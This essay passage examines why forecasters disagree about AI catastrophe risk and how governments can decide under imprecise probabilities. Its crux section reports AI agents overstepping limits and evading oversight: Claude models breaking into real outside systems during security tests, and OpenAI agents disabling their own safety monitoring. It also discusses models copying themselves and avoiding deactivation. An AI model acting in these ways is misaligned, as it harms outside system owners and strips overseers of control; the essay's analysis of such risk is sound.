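The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. The question that most narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid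 deactivation "in the wild".

The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. Some of that group would find a yes alarming because it meant dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

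| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push these two further apart. They converge only if the answer is no, because Yael would then relax a little. Combining their two forecasts of the test result gives a 22.2% chance of a yes, so the gap they can expect afterwards is

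$$0.222\times 30.3+0.778\times 19.2\approx 21.7$$

That is about one percentage point less than before, or roughly 5% of the disagreement. (Rosenberg and colleagues put it at 1.2 points.)

Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the test one uses. If Yael is right that a yes has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, as it should if Yael's credences are consistent. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9. The 5% gain therefore assumes that Yael somewhat overestimates the chance of a yes.

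The question stays open until December 31, 2030, but companies have since reported some behaviour of the kind it describes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

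These incidents don't count as a yes, because that requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low in July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Sceptics who wanted real examples before worrying now have some, though the incidents show recklessness more than an AI trying to survive.

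Many popular topics mattered little. Whether the American economy grows by more than 4% a year until 2030, for instance, wouldn't have changed the median estimate in either group.

Participants disagreed about whether some developments would make catastrophe more or less likely. One was the world economy growing by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten people thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth might show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had managed to control it. Both groups were split on this question, so people who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower it.

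Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about the researchers said that such a change wouldn't affect their own forecast at all. If each group defers to its own experts, deference can't close the gap between their forecasts.

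### Slow change and abler species

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to two starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the record of more capable species displacing less capable ones, as humans displaced the large mammals of most continents. These assumptions are close to the analogies with electricity and with chimpanzees, and they still influenced people who had spent weeks examining the evidence together.

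The finding is an interpretation of what 22 people wrote, and people sometimes give reasons that didn't produce their estimates. But it fits the numbers. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. However, the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time, robots to lag behind software, and people to hold back some systems because of cost or caution.

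The groups also differed over long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that worried people need such arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can simply say that it has never happened. Another replied that needing long arguments doesn't excuse them, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That warning is fair, but it supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because they too expected machines to overtake people at nearly all mental work within the century, and there is no historical precedent for what would follow.

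The two groups nearly agreed when asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. The table gives their median probabilities that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
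| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and a forecast of the wider event doesn't show how much the two groups disagreed about its worst part. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the more worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics still didn't think AI was harmless, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

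### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
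|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected more change than superforecasters in climate technology, and there this made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

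The typical individual forecaster also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This gives some support to the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score very well until one happens.

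Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it gives little help in deciding whose p(doom) to trust. But the accuracy scores also covered subjects other than AI, such as bioweapons and hydrogen prices. Accuracy on AI questions alone might have been more informative.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done so to a lesser degree. Only company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

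### From the pace of AI to catastrophe

People who were wrong about how fast AI would improve have a reason to reconsider their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe and makes a catastrophe possible sooner. It is also evidence against any general expectation that the world changes slowly.

How far this should change someone's estimate depends on what they already thought powerful AI would do. When the institute asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' figure.

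To see where the limit comes from, suppose a forecaster gives 80% credence to a "slow" view of AI, on which catastrophe has a 0.5% chance, and 20% to a "fast" view, on which it has a 10% chance. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 2.4%. Now suppose the fast view predicted the four results in the table as well as the experts did, and the slow view predicted them as well as the superforecasters did. If the results all reflect one underlying surprise, a fair likelihood ratio in favor of the fast view might be about 2.5 (24.6% divided by 9.7%). If the results are fully independent, multiplying their individual ratios gives about 65.

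| Likelihood ratio in favour of the fast view | Credence in the fast view | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new evidence) | 20% | 2.4% |
| 2.5 | 39% | 4.2% |
| 65 | 94% | 9.4% |

Evidence about pace can't raise this person's estimate above 10%, however strong it becomes, because 10% is the chance of catastrophe if the fast view is right. Someone else could hold a fast view with a 1% or 60% chance of catastrophe and be just as right about the Mathematical Olympiad. The evidence on pace mainly removes one reason for low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is a long way off. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would pursue aims that nobody intended.

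Fast progress on tests also doesn't imply equally fast change in the world. A sceptic who follows Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every result in the table and still expect slow change, since factories took decades to make good use of electricity. This defence is reasonable, but a forecaster who had expected both slow progress and slow adoption can now rely only on slow adoption.

### Tools or agents

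A similar division appears among people who build AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field asked how much they agreed with statements, rather than asking for probabilities, and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others were overstating the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species, that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

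Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought people could always switch off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

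But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The eleven sceptics of 2023 are a better test of Field's explanation. They read the arguments, questioned the people who made them and could repeat them accurately, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points.

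Field's own experiment had a similar result. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, ranging from a vivid account of near-future AI to an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed their views, but a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. About one in ten of those invited had replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages may not describe the field as a whole. Still, 77% of respondents, including most of the academics and engineers, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people evidently hold the tool view but still think the danger is worth some attention.

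### Asking the machines

If people's estimates depend so much on their starting assumptions, someone might hope for a forecaster that doesn't share them. On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by language models. At launch, it reported the median forecast of four models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

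For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the models' median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than double those of the LEAP experts. For 2050, the models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Each model also forecast how capable the best AI would be in six months. Assuming faster progress than forecast raised the models' estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about 1.4, which would take the median from 0.47% to roughly 0.7%. As with the superforecasters, the pace of AI has a moderate effect on these forecasts.

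The institute argues that the models' forecasts should be taken seriously because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. That is impressive, but the same problem applies to models as to human forecasters, whose accuracy on questions with known answers told us almost nothing about whose long-term estimates to believe.

The models' priors are also unlikely to be independent of human ones, because the human writing they learned from very probably includes published p(doom) figures. People who worry about AI have probably written more about it than people who never think about it, so a model could pick up a higher prior from the volume of text alone. Its developer then trains it further on which answers to give, and AI companies have their own views about how their products should discuss extinction.

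The models gave 6% where the experts gave 2%, so they aren't just repeating a panel's median. Their estimates also differed fivefold from one model to another, even though the models were probably trained on much the same public writing. But nobody has explained those differences, which could come from later training as easily as from better reasoning.

Whether the models' answers are independent makes a large difference. Suppose someone starts at 2% and thinks that a worried answer from one model should double their odds. Four independent answers would take them to about 25%, while four answers that all repeat one source would take them only to about 4%. Human forecasters read each other too, but the 169 people have different careers and experiences, while the four models come from two companies.

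Researchers could test this by training a model on text with all discussion of AI risk removed, then giving it the facts about current systems and asking for a forecast. This would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove everything relevant because stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. Without such a test, the 6% is better read as a summary of what people have written, weighted in ways nobody fully understands, than as independent evidence.

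## Making decisions when priors are disputed

People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on what to do, because a decision often needs much less than an exact probability. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe and cost 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the risk without the policy is *p*, halving it saves *p*/2 of that loss on average, so the policy pays in expectation when

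$$\frac{p}{2}>0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>2\%$$

| Risk without the policy | Expected loss if nobody acts | Expected loss with the policy, including its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 13.5% |

The losses are shares of what the catastrophe would destroy. A forecaster whose credence ranges from 0.1% to 25% can't tell from this table whether the policy is worthwhile. If the range is 5% to 25%, the policy is worthwhile at every value, so arguing about which value is closer to the truth won't change the choice.

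The worried forecasters' final estimates in the 2023 study ranged from 2.4% to 55%, yet all of them should support this policy. The sceptics' final estimates were 2% or below, so none of them should support it (at exactly 2%, supporting and opposing it are equally good). Only the disagreement between the two groups affects the decision.

The threshold also depends on the policy's cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of the country's output per head. By that measure, the policy above would cost $100,000 per person even if deaths were the only loss. A policy that cost $1,000 per person and halved the risk of everyone dying would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.02%, which is a sixth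 of the typical sceptic's estimate of 0.12%.

In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of output a year on AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The weak point in all these calculations is the claim that a policy halves the risk. If a forecaster thinks a pause in AI development is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, the expected benefit is zero, and no prior about catastrophe, however high, would justify the pause.

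A published p(doom) may also be the wrong number to compare with the threshold. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 20% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and is 95% sure that they will act. The forecaster's p(doom) is 1.95%, just under the threshold, even though acting removes nearly all of the danger.

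### Choosing with a range

When the range straddles the threshold, someone with an imprecise credence needs a rule for choosing. Maximizing expected value no longer gives a single answer, because each probability in the credal set gives its own. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several replacements, of which three come up most often:

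- **Maximality:** an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.
- **E-admissibility:** an option is permissible only if at least one probability in the set makes it the best available, or equal best.
- **Worst case (Γ-maximin):** choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

As Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out, all three agree with ordinary expected value when the set has only one member. Applied to the policy that costs 1% and halves the risk, they give these results:

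| Rule | Credence from 0.1% to 25% | Credence from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Adopt or decline | Adopt |
| E-admissibility | Adopt or decline | Adopt |
| Worst case | Adopt | Adopt |

The worst-case rule favours the policy because the highest expected loss is 25% without it and 13.5% with it. A best-case rule would reject the policy because the lowest expected loss is 0.1% without it and 1.05% with it.

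Maximality and E-admissibility can give different results when there is a third option. Suppose a half-measure cuts the risk by a quarter and costs 0.6%. It beats the full policy at a risk of 1% and beats doing nothing at 5%, so maximality permits it. But it isn't the best option at any probability in the range, so E-admissibility forbids it. A committee might well settle on such a compromise even though none of its members would choose it alone.

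The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends only on the most pessimistic member of the set. The rule also doesn't reliably favor caution about AI. If one member puts the risk at 25% and implies that the policy would raise it by half, the worst case with the policy becomes 38.5%, and the rule favors doing nothing.

Jon Williamson, who defends maximum entropy, has objected that imprecise credences lead to paralysis because they leave people unable to rank their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason to use imprecise credences is to represent this inability. That seems right, but a government still has to decide. If both options are permissible, it can choose on other grounds, such as which would be easier to reverse.

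### Elga's two bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule of this kind is acceptable, and that perfectly rational people therefore have precise credences. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim *H*, one right after the other. The person knows that both bets are coming, learns nothing in between and cares only about the money.

| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
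| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one bet, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. If a person's credence instead runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If each bet is optional, the person may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both.

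Similarly, a legislature with no settled view on how fast AI will advance might reject a programme that pays off only if progress is slow, and later reject one that pays off only if progress is fast. Funding both would have guaranteed a gain.

One of several repairs Elga considers is to bet as if one's credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. This would prevent the mistake, but if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45%, it's odd for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if *H* is true. The midpoint also depends on the scale, as even splits do. The midpoint between 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6% on a probability scale, which is above the 2% threshold and favours the policy, but about 1.8% on a logarithmic scale of odds, which is below the threshold and counts against the policy.

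Another repair is to say that refusing A narrows the person's range of probabilities, so that B becomes attractive. Elga objects that choosing to wear a rain poncho would then make a person more confident of rain, though the choice is no evidence about the weather. He also rejects a rule against irrational sequences of choices, because someone who has refused A faces exactly the same possible gains and losses from B as someone who was never offered A. He thinks the same choices must therefore be rational for both.

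Someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will not refuse both bets. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains why, using the same range of 10% to 80%. A person who has accepted A will also accept B, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding only A risks an expected loss of $5. A person who has refused A will also refuse B, because B alone risks an expected loss of $7.50. Someone who foresees this is choosing between both bets and neither, and the worst-case rule favours both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the rule always avoids refusing both bets if the person is certain of staying rational and remembering the first choice. He also proves that maximality and E-admissibility still allow refusing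 both.

Elga's remaining complaint is that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, which is a serious defect in a rule for managing dangerous technology. In the earlier example of an ambiguous safety test, either result turned a forecaster's credence of exactly 5% into a range that reached above 8%. Suppose a policy halves the risk and costs 3% as much as the catastrophe would, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 6%. Before the test, the forecaster prefers to do nothing. After either result, the worst case is above 6%, so the rule requires the policy. The forecaster can see this in advance and currently considers the policy a waste, so would pay to avoid the safety test even if the test were free.

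Mahtani rejects the defence for a different reason. The defence works only if people can predict how they will respond to the second bet, and people with imprecise credences typically waver. Someone offered a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains on some distant day might accept on a whim and refuse the same offer five minutes later.

Others deny that refusing both bets is always a mistake. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that the same reasoning would rule out incomparable goods, which seems too strong a conclusion. A person torn between two careers might also make two defensible choices that add up to a bad result.

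Refusing both bets does look foolish if a person knows both are coming, but the obvious remedy is to evaluate them together. Taking both has a higher expected value than taking neither on every probability in the range, so even maximality forbids refusing both if the person chooses a whole plan at the start. This doesn't fully answer Elga, who can ask why anyone should stick to the plan once the second bet is offered. For public policy, his example is still a good reason to compare packages of measures. It's a weak reason to pick a single p(doom), because a legislature that chose 12.6% arbitrarily would secure the $5 but could still badly misjudge the risk.

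### Reasons a state can give

A government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, whereas a private company can act on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on this principle. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would burden particular people and companies, who could fairly ask for a justification. Telling them that some experts put the risk at 10% would be a poor answer if those experts couldn't explain their estimate.

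The public may also misunderstand where the number comes from. Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most probabilities people hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser put the chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admitted that this was a guess, the client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

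This is a strong objection to resting a ban on a bare number. But a government that does nothing still relies on an estimate. If it rejects the policy with the 2% threshold as too expensive, it is acting as though the risk were below 2%, and the people exposed to the risk can ask for reasons too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, so that claim needs the same support as the one they reject.

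They could answer that a state must justify interfering with people but not leaving them alone. A government can respect this principle of freedom by setting a higher threshold for restrictions. If it gave the costs of a restriction double weight, the threshold in the example would rise from 2% to 4%. But the principle isn't evidence about whether the risk is above or below 4%, and leaving developers alone is less obviously neutral if what they build could kill other people.

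Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are an easy choice where they exist. But requiring every policy to meet this standard would be a mistake, because some precautions, like smoke alarms, are worth having only if the danger is real.

Officials may do best to explain the threshold itself in public. An official who says "this measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.02%, and here is why we can't rule that out" gives people a reason they can examine and dispute, and doesn't have to pretend to know the risk. This works much better for inexpensive measures, such as safety tests, than for stopping AI development, where the threshold would be far higher.

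### How low the bar should be

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already causing. He thought that setting aside such a large risk requires near-certainty that it won't happen, that the editors had no grounds for such certainty, and that people can work on both kinds of harm.

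His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the eve of its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, the shuttle launched, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to settle the risk, but the managers still had to choose whether to launch or wait.

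Price suggests that we should accept a risk from AI no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. He calls this limit very crude. It is also hard to apply, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and it's unclear what counts as one "flight" of AI. Requiring proof of this level of safety before release would probably block nearly every new technology. Price's argument is much stronger as a case for investigating the risk. Suppose a research programme costs $100 per person and has a one in ten chance of finding an almost free way to halve the risk. At Jones's value for a life, the programme is worth funding if the risk of everyone dying is above 0.02%, so even the typical sceptic should want it.

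Price claims that the burden of proof is unequal, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but they place it on opposite sides. Price borrows two examples from Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI somewhat as a court treats punishment. The two standards conflict less than they seem, since a doctor can order a cheap test on a slight suspicion and still demand much better evidence before operating.

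Some of the disagreement also comes from two meanings of "cautious", which Yudkowsky illustrated in 2001 with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecast assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. Likewise, a researcher may give AI catastrophe a low probability because a high one sounds wild, but a government that then plans only for the low figure is taking a risk. The distinction doesn't settle which policy to choose, because a cautious government might also fear a treaty that gives someone too much power, or the deaths that Bostrom expects from delaying AI.

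### When tiny probabilities take over

If the probability needed to justify a policy falls as the stakes rise, it could fall without limit. The policy that costs $1,000 per person is worthwhile above a risk of 0.02% if only people alive today count. Counting a million future people for each person now alive, and valuing their lives equally, lowers that threshold to 1 in 5 billion. Almost any story of disaster could then justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such reasoning already persuades some people that AI risk should come before everything else.

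Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is true of most of them. The typical sceptic's 0.12% is about 1 in 830, and aircraft regulators routinely deal with much smaller risks. Jones reaches his conclusion by counting only people now alive, so the case for spending on AI safety needn't depend on astronomical numbers.

Suppose someone really does believe that the risk is one in a billion and that trillions of lives are at stake. The vast number of lives multiplies the dangers of acting as well as those of not acting. A treaty that might prevent extinction might also, with some tiny probability, put a tyrant in power for ever. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that no one can estimate, and an honest range for that difference will include both positive and negative values. Maximality therefore permits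 either choice, despite the vast stakes. Someone who insists on precise credences cannot appeal to such a range, and may have to cap the value of the outcomes or ignore probabilities below some cut-off, which is hard to set without being arbitrary.

Large stakes also don't determine which policy is best. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But a drastic measure has to be better than less drastic alternatives, and that depends on how much more it would reduce the risk than they would.

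### Whether exchanging numbers helps

In October 2026, Harford doubted that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He pointed out that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister who learns that the risk from AI is exactly 10% still doesn't know whether the main danger is a system that escapes control or a weapon that someone designs with AI's help, and these call for different precautions.

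People also disagree about whether a given probability is large. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

Harford's criticism applies to numbers that people exchange without a decision in view. A probability becomes useful once there is a threshold to compare it with. For the policy that costs 1% and halves the risk, a minister needs to know whether an adviser's figure is above 2%, what evidence would bring it below 2%, and why the adviser thinks the policy would halve the risk. The minister doesn't need to know whether the figure is 10% or 20%, because both are above the threshold.
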